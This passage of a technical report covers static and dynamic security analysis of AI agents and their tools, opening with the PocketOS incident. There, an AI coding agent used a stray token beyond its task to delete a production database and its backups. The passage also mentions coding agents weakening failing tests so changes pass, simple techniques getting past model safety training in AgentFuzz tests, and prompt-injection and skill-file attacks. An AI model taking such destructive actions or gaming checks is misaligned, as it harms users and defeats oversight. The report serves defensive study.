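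The agent, which used the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's programming interface, which took nine seconds.

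The volume held production data. Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post in which Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Accounts from the first days, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, were published before the recovery.

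Sources give different dates for the deletion. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he calls April 23 the day before the deletion, which points to Friday, April 24. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the same date. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday and probably the date of Crane's post, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated April 27.

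Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token's powers, and that nothing warned him this one could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that this token had the widest scope. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab's list includes no token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, although users can grant specific permissions to outside apps. Even a token for just the production project might have been able to delete the database.

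When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, but the reply fits Crane's statement that the agent was under written rules against destructive actions, and those rules did not stop it.

### What a scan of the repository would have shown

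Suppose an analyst had scanned PocketOS's repository, the folder with its code and configuration, the week before. The scan would have revealed some links in the chain and missed others:

| Link in the chain | Visible in the repository? |
|---|---|
| The agent could run commands that send web requests | Yes, if its settings were there |
| Only written instructions prohibited destructive actions | Yes, for the project's own rules |
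| A token lay in a file that the agent could read | Yes, if the file was there |
| The token opened the whole Railway account | No, Railway set this |
| Railway's interface deleted volumes immediately | No, Railway set this |
| The backups would disappear with the volume | No, but Railway's documentation said so |
| The agent would decide to delete a volume | No |

The token's location is uncertain. The AI Incident Database report says the agent searched the codebase, while Abdelwahab says only that the token was on the user's machine. An analyst should scan every file the agent can open, because an agent with a shell is not confined to the repository.

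The most important gap concerns what the token permits. A token is a string of characters, and its permissions depend on a record at the provider. A comment in the file might have described the token's purpose as managing domains. Crane intended that use, but the token also permitted deleting volumes. An analyst who relied on the comment would have drawn an edge from the token to "change domains" and missed the edge to "delete volume". Railway's website could have added to the false sense of safety, because a volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours.

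Over-approximation would have caught the danger. If a credential's scope is unknown, the analyzer can assume that it permits everything the provider's interface offers. It would then have reported a path from the agent through the shell and the token to "delete volume". The same assumption raises a false alarm for every properly limited token, which the analyst can clear by, for example, looking up the token's scope in the provider's settings. That takes a few minutes per token and doesn't require running the agent. If nobody can establish the scope, the safest course is to move the token somewhere the agent can't read it.

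The amount of lasting damage an agent can do can also change while the repository stays the same. In the week of the incident, Railway made deletions through its API recoverable for 48 hours. The same agent with the same token could then do less lasting damage, but someone reading PocketOS's code would not see the difference.

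## Untrusted data that can reach dangerous tools

Nobody steered the PocketOS agent toward the deletion. But anyone whose text an agent reads may be able to steer it, and the shop's agent reads emails from strangers. A permission graph shows what the agent can do, but not which of its tools a stranger's words could influence. Taint analysis can show this by tracing data from an untrusted source to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation.

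### Tracing data through one tool

Suppose the shop's order lookup searches the database by customer name:

```python
@tool
def find_orders(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The analysis looks for four things:

- The source is the place where untrusted data enters, here the parameter `name`.
- The path is the route the data takes. `name` becomes part of `query`, which goes to the database.
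- The dangerous operation is `db.execute`, which runs whatever command it receives.
- A cleaning step is code on the path that makes the data harmless. This function has none, so the analyzer raises an alarm.

The database can't tell the name apart from the command around it, so text in the name could change what the command does. The fix is to send the two separately:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
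```

A cleaning step usually protects against only one kind of danger. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), an analyzer for MCP servers, therefore looks for a step that fits the operation: escaping special characters before a shell command, checking the address before a web request, or resolving a file's true location. It raises an alarm only if data can reach the operation without passing through such a step.

### The model in the middle of the path

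In an ordinary web shop, `name` would come straight from a form. In the shop's agent, the model supplies it after reading an email:

```
email --> prompt --> model --> find_orders(name) --> database
```

An analyzer can follow this path up to the model and again after it, but there is no code in between to read. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, point out that CodeQL and Semgrep, another general code analyzer, don't treat a model's output as a source, so they lose every path that runs through a model. The cautious alternative is to assume that anything the model reads can shape anything it outputs. If a prompt contains the inputs p₁ to pₙ, then

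the output is tainted if at least one of p₁, …, pₙ is tainted

This is another case of over-approximation, and it produces an alarm for every pairing of an untrusted source with a dangerous tool. If the shop's agent reads emails, order notes and suppliers' web pages, and can send replies, issue refunds and run shell commands, the analyzer has to report nine combinations. Each new source adds three more. In a free loop, the analyzer can't use the order of steps to rule any of them out.

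Xu and colleagues studied 62 Python files that contain both a model call and a dangerous operation. They listed 353 pairs of a prompt input and an operation. Reviewers judged that in 110 pairs, someone who controlled the input could influence what reached the operation. Flagging every pair finds all 110 but also raises 243 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

The assumption about the model probably causes only a small part of this, since just 7% of the 8,119 inputs in the researchers' full collection had no effect on the output. Flagging every pair also assumes that each output reaches every dangerous operation in the file, which an ordinary analyzer can check by reading the code.

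The researchers' own method, PRISM, handles the two parts separately. Three language models compare each input with a sample output and label what happened to it, for instance that it was copied, summarized, reduced to a yes or no, or ignored. PRISM dismisses an input only if all its labels mean it had no effect. Another language model then judges whether the output reaches the operation. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, precision rose to 72.5% and recall was 93.6%, which works out to 39 false alarms and seven missed pairs.

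PRISM lacks the guarantee of over-approximation because it draws its conclusions from plausible sample values. An input that has no effect on the model's output in those samples might have one when an attacker writes it.

The danger depended heavily on the form of the output. When the model wrote program code based on an input, 52 of 61 pairs were dangerous, compared with none of 11 when it wrote a general summary. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by restricting what the model may output. If the shop's classifier can return only "question", "complaint" or "refund", a stranger may influence which label it picks but can't pass any text through it. The wrong label could still start a refund, so the approval gate is still needed.

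### Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) applies taint analysis to an agent's Python code and combines it with checks on credentials and configuration. Its analyzer scans about 22,000 lines in under a second.

Agent Audit first looks for tool boundaries, the functions that a model can call. It recognizes 12 ways of marking them, including the `@tool` line above `find_orders`. Within each function, it treats parameters, model outputs and web requests as sources and searches for a path to a dangerous operation. Each finding gets a confidence score, which determines how prominently it appears:

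| Finding | Starting score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool function, no cleaning step | 0.90 | Warning |
| In another function, no cleaning step | 0.55 | Information only |
| In a tool function, with a cleaning step | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | Hidden |

Other rules can raise or lower these scores. One lowers the score when the code includes a cleaning step, which looks risky because Agent Audit counts a type check as cleaning. A line confirming that `name` is text would not make the original `find_orders` any safer, but it could lower the score enough to hide the fault.

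The credential search uses more than 40 patterns for keys, tokens and database logins. To discard placeholders, it calculates each candidate's entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i. The string "xxxxxxxx" has an entropy of 0, and a string of eight different characters has an entropy of 3. Real keys are random, so their entropy is high.

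Agent Audit also reads the configuration files that list an agent's MCP servers. It checks for overly broad file system access, servers from unverified sources, exposed secrets, and missing authentication or sandboxing. Other rules cover deceptive servers, such as one whose tool has a name that imitates that of another server's tool or a description that contains hidden instructions to the model.

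To test it, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities:

| | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Agent Audit has 95% recall and 87% precision. The table row for Bandit, a security checker for Python, accounts for only 37 vulnerabilities, and the paper doesn't explain why the other five are missing.

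The comparison depends heavily on what the benchmark contains. Of the 42 vulnerabilities, Semgrep found none of the ten in MCP configuration and one of the 12 exposed credentials. If these groups don't overlap, it found nine of the remaining 20. Agent Audit is still well ahead, but much of its lead comes from reading files that the other two don't analyze. The team that wrote the rules also chose the samples.

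Its main limitation is that it traces data within one function at a time. Suppose the shop's developer moves the database call into a helper:

```python
def run_query(sql):
    return db.execute(sql)
```

If `find_orders` builds the command and passes it to `run_query`, neither function contains the whole path. Agent Audit could still flag `run_query`, because it treats every parameter as a source, but only with the lower score. It would do the same even if every caller passed a fixed, harmless command.

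Such splits are common. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which examined 200 MCP server projects, concludes that faults often become visible only when one traces a tool's complete path. VIPER-MCP therefore follows data across functions.

How well static analysis works also depends on the programming language. Agent Audit checks JavaScript only by matching text patterns. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a different static analyzer flagged both of the deliberately vulnerable Python servers in a test collection but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't parse them properly. Running the servers exposed vulnerabilities in all nine.

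### Suspected and confirmed faults

A path that an analyzer finds in the code is a suspected fault until someone confirms it by running the agent and triggering the harmful effect.

Most suspected faults may be false alarms. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier static analyzer, LLMSmith, on 20 popular open-source agents, and 10 of its 342 alarms were correct. In some of the false alarms, users had no control over the data that reached the flagged operation. In others, LLMSmith connected the wrong functions because it matched calls by name, or it failed to recognize a data-cleaning step that the developers had written themselves.

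The researchers' own tool, AgentFuzz, also begins with static analysis, which found 828 dangerous operations in the 20 agents. For each operation, it writes a plain-English request that should lead the agent there, runs the agent, and revises the request based on how close the agent came. AgentFuzz confirmed 34 faults with no false alarms. In 14 of them, the model's instructions or safety training blocked real harm, but simple, well-known techniques got past these defenses. An analyzer therefore shouldn't count an instruction in a prompt as a cleaning step.

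Running the agent also misses faults. When the researchers reviewed 83 of the operations that AgentFuzz had cleared, they found one real fault. At that rate, all the cleared operations together would contain about ten faults, and AgentFuzz's recall would be a little under 80%. The paper reports 97%, but counts only faults that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found. The lower estimate is based on a single fault, so the true recall could be considerably higher or lower.

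Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, put more work into the graph before running anything. Their tool, AgentLens, has four stages:

1. It reads the code and configuration and builds a graph of the agent's components, with edges for calls, data flows and control flows.
2. It marks components that may have a weakness, using public vulnerability databases and a scan by Claude Code, and notes any safeguards.
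3. It searches for paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations that could do harm, and removes duplicates.
4. For each path, a language model writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the agent through it and checks for the harmful effect, and security experts review the findings.

In five open-source programming agents, the second stage marked 535 components. The graph eliminated most of the isolated warnings before any test began, leaving 70 paths, and AgentLens confirmed faults in 44 of them. The whole process took about 40 minutes per agent.

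Confirming a fault doesn't establish how serious it is. In one case, the programming agent Aider requested an internal network address because no code checked the destination. The address came from a project document that an outsider could have written. But the test conversation also included an instruction to fetch the address, and the user had to agree. The missing check is a real gap, though an attacker would need some cooperation to exploit it.

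The 26 unconfirmed paths aren't necessarily safe either. When Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, it missed five.

A test can also fail because the model refuses to carry out the attack. Xu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to reproduce prompt-injection vulnerabilities that OpenClaw's developers had already closed. Only six still worked, and the researchers attribute the other failures to the models' safety training. An unguarded path from untrusted data to a dangerous tool is a behavioral gap even if the current model refuses to follow it, because the attack could work once the developer switches to a cheaper model.

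Recordings of real runs can help decide which alarms to examine first. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests moving an alarm down the list if no user, model or tool output ever influences the value in question, and up if someone has observed model output flowing into a shell command.

### How one tool can score 95% and zero

Lv and colleagues compared three tools on Aider and on Langflow, an application for building agents. They counted only the vulnerabilities that they could validate:

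| | Langflow | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's zero on Langflow seems hard to reconcile with its 95% recall, but the two studies measured different things.

On Agent Audit's own benchmark, a finding counts if it matches the file and line of a known vulnerability, whether or not the agent would ever execute that line. In Lv and colleagues' study, a finding counts only if it is shown to be harmful when the agent runs. For example, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials, but these did no harm. Agent Audit is supposed to lower its confidence in findings from test files, so either that rule failed or the researchers included findings with low scores.

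The code also differed. The benchmark consists of small samples built around particular flaws, whereas Langflow had about 45,000 lines when Liu and colleagues tested it. The relevant data may pass through many functions, and Agent Audit can't trace it through them. AgentLens also looks for faults that require several weaknesses in sequence.

Agent Audit can still be useful on real agents despite the zero result. In Aider, it found three vulnerabilities, while AgentFuzz found none. AgentFuzz had identified 171 routes to 44 dangerous operations in Aider, but none of its 30 test messages reached any of those operations.

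Both comparisons favor the authors' own tool. The list of vulnerabilities in the second comparison came from the three tools being compared, so nobody knows how many all three missed. A developer choosing a scanner would learn more by running each candidate on an agent with a few known faults and counting how many it finds.

### Data that travels too far

Private data is also worth tracing, because an agent can leak it even without an attacker. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to send a courier the delivery address for an order. The order lookup returns the whole record, including the customer's phone number and payment details, and the agent pastes all of it into the message.

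Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool returned, and D_trans is the part that reached the outsider. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is anything else the task needs. In the example, D_trans includes the address, which is in D_int, and the phone number and payment details, which are in neither D_int nor D_nec.

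As with the shop's records and newsletter agents, the fault lies in the combination of functions. AgentRaft first finds every pair of functions in which one can accept the type of data the other returns. A language model then removes pairs that make no sense, such as reading an email and then reading a file. The remaining pairs form a graph. For 233 functions in four test agents, the graph contained 653 of the 720 real connections and 42 false ones.

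AgentRaft then lists every route from a function that reads private data to one that sends data out. It writes five ordinary requests for each route and runs the agent on them. Three language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary. Of 474 routes in the four test agents, AgentRaft reported 319, and reviewers confirmed 295, a precision of 92%. In one of the agents, 150 requests guided by the graph exposed 75 of 76 known cases, while 300 unguided requests exposed fewer than a fifth.

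Next, the researchers ran five existing agents with the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At least one of the five requests led to over-exposure in 759 of 2,337 tests of a route (32%). The share of individual runs varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Runs with over-exposure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12% |
| Hermes | 23% |
| OpenClaw | 31% |
| Gemini CLI | 32% |
| Codex | 34% |

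The model and tools were identical, so most of this nearly threefold difference must come from the scaffolding. Lin and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much retrieved text each agent keeps and passes on. The figures don't show how Codex or Gemini CLI behave with their makers' own models, which may handle private data more carefully.

AgentRaft needs to run the agent to find out what it sends, but an analyst can list the risky routes from the graph alone. The simplest fix is often to make the first tool return less data. If the shop had a lookup that returned only the delivery address, the agent couldn't forward the payment details.

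Attackers can also use chains of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which searches for vulnerabilities that span several tools. In a sample of 100 servers, it found 19 confirmed cases. A language model working alone found six of them, and the three other scanners were set up to examine only one tool at a time.

### Summarizing what a tool really does

All these methods depend on knowing what each tool does, but a tool's description may leave something out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics, including the length of the text, over the network. The tool's description doesn't mention that it sends this data.

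They propose to derive a short summary, or synopsis, from the tool's code. The analyzer starts where the tool begins and finds every call it can make to a library function that touches files or the network. It then records which input influences which effect:

```
path     -->  writes a file
content  -->  writes a file
content  -->  sends data over the network
```

An analyst who compares the synopsis with the tool's description will notice the network connection before the tool runs. Taint analysis also uses the synopsis instead of assuming that an unknown tool might do anything.

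But a synopsis can't specify which file the tool will write, because the model chooses the path during the run. A rule such as "write only in the project folder" would therefore block the tool entirely. To solve this, Adam and colleagues have the tool's developer wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox that receives its limits with every call. Static analysis then verifies that every operation has a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the limits.

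They tested a prototype on three programming scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one:

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Synopsis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Synopsis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers chose the six cases, which can illustrate the idea but can't establish how often it works. The prototype also received a correct policy for every request, and writing such policies is a hard problem. It analyzes only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make effects easy to find. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the researchers expect more false alarms. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the shop would also need proof that the server runs the code that the prototype analyzed.

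## Using the checks before release and knowing when results expire

The result of a check applies only to the version of the agent that was checked. The shop's developer may change the code several times a week, and a company that supplies tools may change its server without telling the shop. A team therefore has to repeat the checks when it changes its own code and find out when its suppliers change theirs.

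### Running the checks on each change

Software teams usually have a pipeline that builds and tests each proposed code change before anyone can merge it. Static checks are fast enough to run there. Agentproof takes 0.1 seconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes, APSIS takes 0.7 seconds per workflow, Agent Audit takes 0.9 seconds for 22,000 lines, and IAL-Scan's static steps take 3.8 seconds per project. AgentLens, which also runs the agent, takes about 40 minutes. The shop could run the static checks on every change and AgentLens before each release.

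The pipeline needs protection from the changes it examines. Xavier and colleagues assume that an attacker may rewrite the workflow but can't alter the pipeline's settings, the checker or the code that extracts the graph. This separation also guards against programming agents that take shortcuts. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), such agents may delete or weaken failing tests so that a change passes. An agent that can edit the list of ignored findings could suppress a warning in the same way. On GitHub, a team can require a particular person's approval for any change to that list.

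### Which findings block a release

A release rule has to weigh how likely an alarm is to be right against the harm the fault could do. If every alarm blocked a release, developers would soon look for ways around the checks. A workable rule for the shop might be:

| Finding | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in any setting, with a witness path | Drafts never reach the sending step | Blocks the release |
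| A breach of a written policy | A refund can skip the owner's approval | Blocks the release unless the owner grants an exception |
| A possible route to an action that nobody can undo | Text from an email may reach the shell | Blocks the release until someone has examined the route |
| Any other alarm | The checker can't find a loop's limit | Goes to a named person with a deadline |

A tool's confidence levels can't replace such a rule. Agent Audit's top level, BLOCK, requires a score of at least 0.92. The finding for the unsafe database search in `find_orders` starts at 0.90, so a team that delayed release only for BLOCK findings could release the unsafe code.

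Alarms from a single scanner can also differ widely in reliability. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers for suspicious text patterns and labeled 294 of the findings by hand. Of these, 56% were correct, but the share was 93% for software packages without a fixed version and only 17% for command injection, in which outside data can alter a command. Command injection is too dangerous to ignore, but blocking code whenever this alarm appears would mostly block sound code. Taint analysis could settle many of these cases by showing whether outside data reaches the command.

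Some correct findings are acceptable. A dead end may be deliberate, for instance if the workflow halts there after an error. The team should then record the decision:

```
finding:      dead end at "halt_on_error"
path:         start > classify > halt_on_error
reason:       stops on purpose after alerting the owner
accepted by:  the shop's developer
valid while:  the step still sends the alert
review by:    1 March 2027
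```

Each recorded exception should cover only one finding, because an exception for a whole rule or folder also hides later faults. Agentproof can exclude individual steps. Agent Audit can exclude rules and folders, and it can report only findings that are new since an earlier scan. This last option lets a team start scanning old code without having to deal with every existing alarm at once, but it also leaves out old faults that nobody has examined. An exposed token like the one in the PocketOS incident could go unreported for years. Each old finding therefore needs an owner and a deadline too.

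### Advice, and evidence that teams follow it

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* recommends reviewing designs before anyone writes code, scanning every proposed change and testing the deployed application. Its list of common mistakes includes scanning only at deployment and relying on rule-based static analysis.

AWS argues that a rule for unsafe database commands won't detect a broken chain of authorization between agents. Kraishan's results support this criticism of simple pattern matching, but the criticism applies less to graph checks, whose rules follow the connections between agents and tools. AWS recommends scanning with AI instead, using its own product, but gives no error rates. Language models raised many false alarms on the APSIS benchmark, though AWS advises checking each finding in several stages, which might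 remove many false alarms.

In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses that deploy agents, OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of agents, each with an accountable owner. If an update gives a tool a new action, the agent shouldn't be able to use that action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. OpenAI also recommends testing tools in combination, and cautions that scanning can't replace knowing where a tool came from or enforcing limits while the agent runs.

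The best-known list of risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 contributors. Agent Audit has rules in all ten categories, but it may still miss most of the faults in a given category. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real security incidents for its newer list, which covers language-model applications in general. These lists help a team decide what to look for, but they don't measure how well any check works.

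There is much less evidence of what teams actually do. AWS and OpenAI don't say how many teams follow their advice, and OpenAI's guide doesn't describe how the company checks its own agents' scaffolding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, who co-led an OWASP report on agent governance, saying most organizations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, but this is an expert's impression rather than a survey result.

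Framework makers provide some checks, such as the validators in LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework. But APSIS found bugs in LangChain's and NVIDIA's own code, so whatever checks those companies ran had missed them.

### What a vendor's scan counts

In *We scanned 53 AI agent repos. 80% had security issues*, cloakmaster presents results from Inkog, a static analyzer that the post promotes. Inkog raised at least one alarm in 42 of 53 popular repositories, and a critical alarm in 20. The most common alarm was for missing human oversight of tools that execute code, followed by loops with no exit condition.

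The 80% is the share of repositories with an alarm. The post doesn't report how many alarms were correct or whether any of these agents had failed. Large projects are also more likely to trigger a false alarm somewhere. If a scanner wrongly flags one file in 50, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 80% of perfectly sound projects with 80 files each:

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80

The repositories also include frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. A framework supplies the parts for an approval gate, and each developer decides where to add one. A missing gate in the framework's own code is therefore not a fault in any particular agent. Even in a finished agent, a missing gate is a fault only if the action needs approval.

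Kraishan's census is more informative because it corrects for false alarms. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers, and the correction lowered that share to about 7.6%. Kraishan still calls the findings "risk indicators", since nobody ran the servers to confirm them.

### When a passed check expires

A passed check expires when something it relied on changes. This may be a file the checker read or an assumption it made, such as how the framework runs a graph. A baseline is a copy of such items, or of their hashes, saved when the check passed. Comparing the agent with its baseline reveals changes only to items the baseline includes.

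| Event | What to check again | Would a baseline reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A server changes its tool definitions | Permissions, gates and data flows involving those tools | Yes, if it includes the definitions |
| A tool behaves differently under the same definition | The same, plus error handling | Only if it includes sample responses |
| A new agent joins during a run | Combined permissions, data flows, gates and locks | Only if the system compares its agents during the run |
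| Someone edits a prompt or skill file | Instructions on errors, trust and escalation, and any code in the skill | Yes, if it includes the file |
| The team upgrades the framework | The extracted graph, default limits and error handling | It reveals the new version, but not what behaves differently |
| The team replaces the model | Tests and accepted findings that relied on the old model | Yes, if the configuration names an exact version |

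### Changes at a tool server

Tool servers change often. Among the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertise. In 40.6%, some changes were silent, meaning the description or address changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes may be harmless rewordings, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed them. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a team has to save its own copy.

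*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) gives examples of changes such a copy can reveal, such as a tool that was read-only at approval but later offers to change data or starts to request personal information. The baseline has to be tied to the server's verified identity. Otherwise, an impostor could supply the definitions that the team saves as trustworthy. The security company Trail of Bits offers a wrapper that saves a server's configuration on first use and requires a person to approve updates (*Model Context Protocol*). It protects against later changes, but not against a server that was already malicious when the team first used it.

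Saved tool definitions can't reveal a change in a tool's behavior if its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools from 16 MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the server versions were pinned, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. One possible reason is that a pinned server may still use libraries or remote services that change.

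ProbeID, the researchers' verification tool, sends sample requests to a trusted tool and saves the responses. Later, it repeats a random selection and compares the results, ignoring details such as timestamps. If a change affects a share q of possible requests, the chance that m random samples all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If a change affects 5% of requests, 20 samples will miss it 36% of the time and 64 samples will miss it 4% of the time. Sampling cannot reveal a change that leaves the response the same, such as a mail tool secretly sending a copy to a stranger. It is also unsuitable for the shop's refund tool unless the payment service has a test mode, because each sample could pay out money.

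How often to re-check live tools is still unclear. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days but could not observe the tools themselves. It found that focusing on entries that had changed before misses too many other changes. It recommends linking each approval to the exact content approved and regularly re-checking all entries.

### New agents, prompts and skills

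Suppose the shop's system can start a newsletter agent during a run. Once it does, the earlier results no longer cover the enlarged system, and comparing the repository with its baseline may show no change. Xavier and colleagues recommend either checking the new graph or preventing such changes.

The new check can be small if the existing connections stay the same, because every new route must then pass through the new agent. For data flows, the checker can search backward from that agent to find the private or untrusted data that reaches it, and forward to find the operations it can influence. It then tests each combination against the shop's rules. Any new route around an approval gate must also pass through this agent.

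Editing a prompt doesn't change the workflow graph, so results about connections and coded limits still hold, but someone has to reread the instructions. OWASP recommends reviewing edits to a programming agent's instruction files as strictly as changes to the pipeline, and not letting the agent edit those files without approval.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends saving a hash of each installed skill and raising an alert if it changes. It cites research by the security company Snyk in which three lines of text in a skill file were enough to steal a user's login keys.

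A hash of the skill's own files can still miss an attack. The skill may load an outside package that has changed, or write instructions into the agent's memory, where they remain after someone removes the skill. The baseline should therefore include the memory files and the exact version of every package, although legitimate memory updates will cause frequent alerts.

Scanning every new skill for malicious content would produce many more false alarms. OWASP cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that rate, a scanner with APSIS's recall and false-positive rate would raise about 60 false alarms for every malicious skill it found. Comparing hashes is more manageable because the team reviews only skills that have changed, but the team still has to examine each skill carefully before approving it for the first time.

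### Framework upgrades and new models

A framework upgrade can change how an agent behaves even if the team's own code stays the same. IAL-Scan may pass a loop because the framework's default limit bounds it, so an upgrade that removes the default leaves the loop unbounded. An upgrade can also break a checker such as Agentproof, which reads internal structures that differ between framework versions. To test for this, a team can keep a small workflow with a known dead end and run the checker on it after an upgrade. If the checker no longer reports the dead end, the team can't trust its other results either.

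Automatic upgrades can also install malicious code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package that CrewAI and other frameworks use to call models. The release was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. A team that had pinned the exact version and hash of each package would not have installed it automatically.

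Replacing the model invalidates fewer static results because over-approximation already allows for any model output. Coded limits, permission checks and gates that cover every route still hold, but results that relied on the old model's usual behavior no longer do. For example, in Khan's experiment, LangGraph ran tools out of order with GPT-4o-mini but never with Claude Haiku 4.5. If the shop switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-4o-mini, this fault could appear without any change to the orchestration code.

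A baseline can also miss a change of model if the configuration uses a general model name that the provider can point to a newer version. OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but it doesn't mention a new model. The shop's developer should add model changes to the list and write the exact model version under "valid while" for every accepted finding that depends on the model's behavior.

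## What incident records show remains unaddressed

When an agent does serious harm, it is tempting to say that reading its code would have prevented it. That claim holds only under three conditions:

- An analyst could have seen the fault in the scaffolding before the incident.
- A check for the fault exists, or someone could write one.
- Repairing the fault would have stopped the harm.

The PocketOS deletion meets these conditions only if the analyst looked up the stray token's scope or assumed it was as broad as possible. Other failures leave no flaw in the scaffolding to find. For example, the shop's agent could confuse two customers named Smith and refund the wrong one even if every line of its code is sound.

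### Three collections of incidents

Three large collections of incidents appeared in 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes 487 events disclosed since 2022. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause and rebuilds 96 of them using a system called ROGUE-AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) classifies how interactions between people and agents break down, using 695 incidents.

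| Collection | Where the records come from | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and the press | Events with an agent-specific mechanism and a supporting quotation, even if nobody came to harm |
| ROGUE-AI | Six rounds of web searches for incidents first reported from January 2025 to October 2026 | Confirmed events in which an action the agent chose did harm or achieved an attacker's goal |
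| Human-agent incidents | Two public databases of AI incidents | Actual failures between a deployed agent and people, including chatbots |

Many of these records describe no actual harm. In the registry, 336 records involve a generative AI system that took the action itself, and 81 of them (24%) report harm to a real person or organization. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed before any known harm. Of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, 72 did harm in actual use, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on real products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns.

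These shares are not failure rates, because nobody counts the runs that went well. They also depend on who publishes incidents. One independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records, and excluding the ten largest sources raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 40%.

The share of harmful incidents that involve an attacker differs between the collections. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 incidents with harm in actual use had no attacker, compared with 34 of 81 in the registry. Kumar and colleagues also count 92 safety failures without an attacker, but that number covers the whole registry, including 44 failures of physical machines without generative AI and ten cases in which the AI did not take the action itself.

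The disagreement is probably due in part to which incidents each source includes. The registry covers three more years and counts real-world attacks, whereas ROGUE-AI excludes agents with malicious owners and groups attack campaigns separately. Even by the registry's count, checks aimed only at attackers would miss about two fifths of the harmful incidents.

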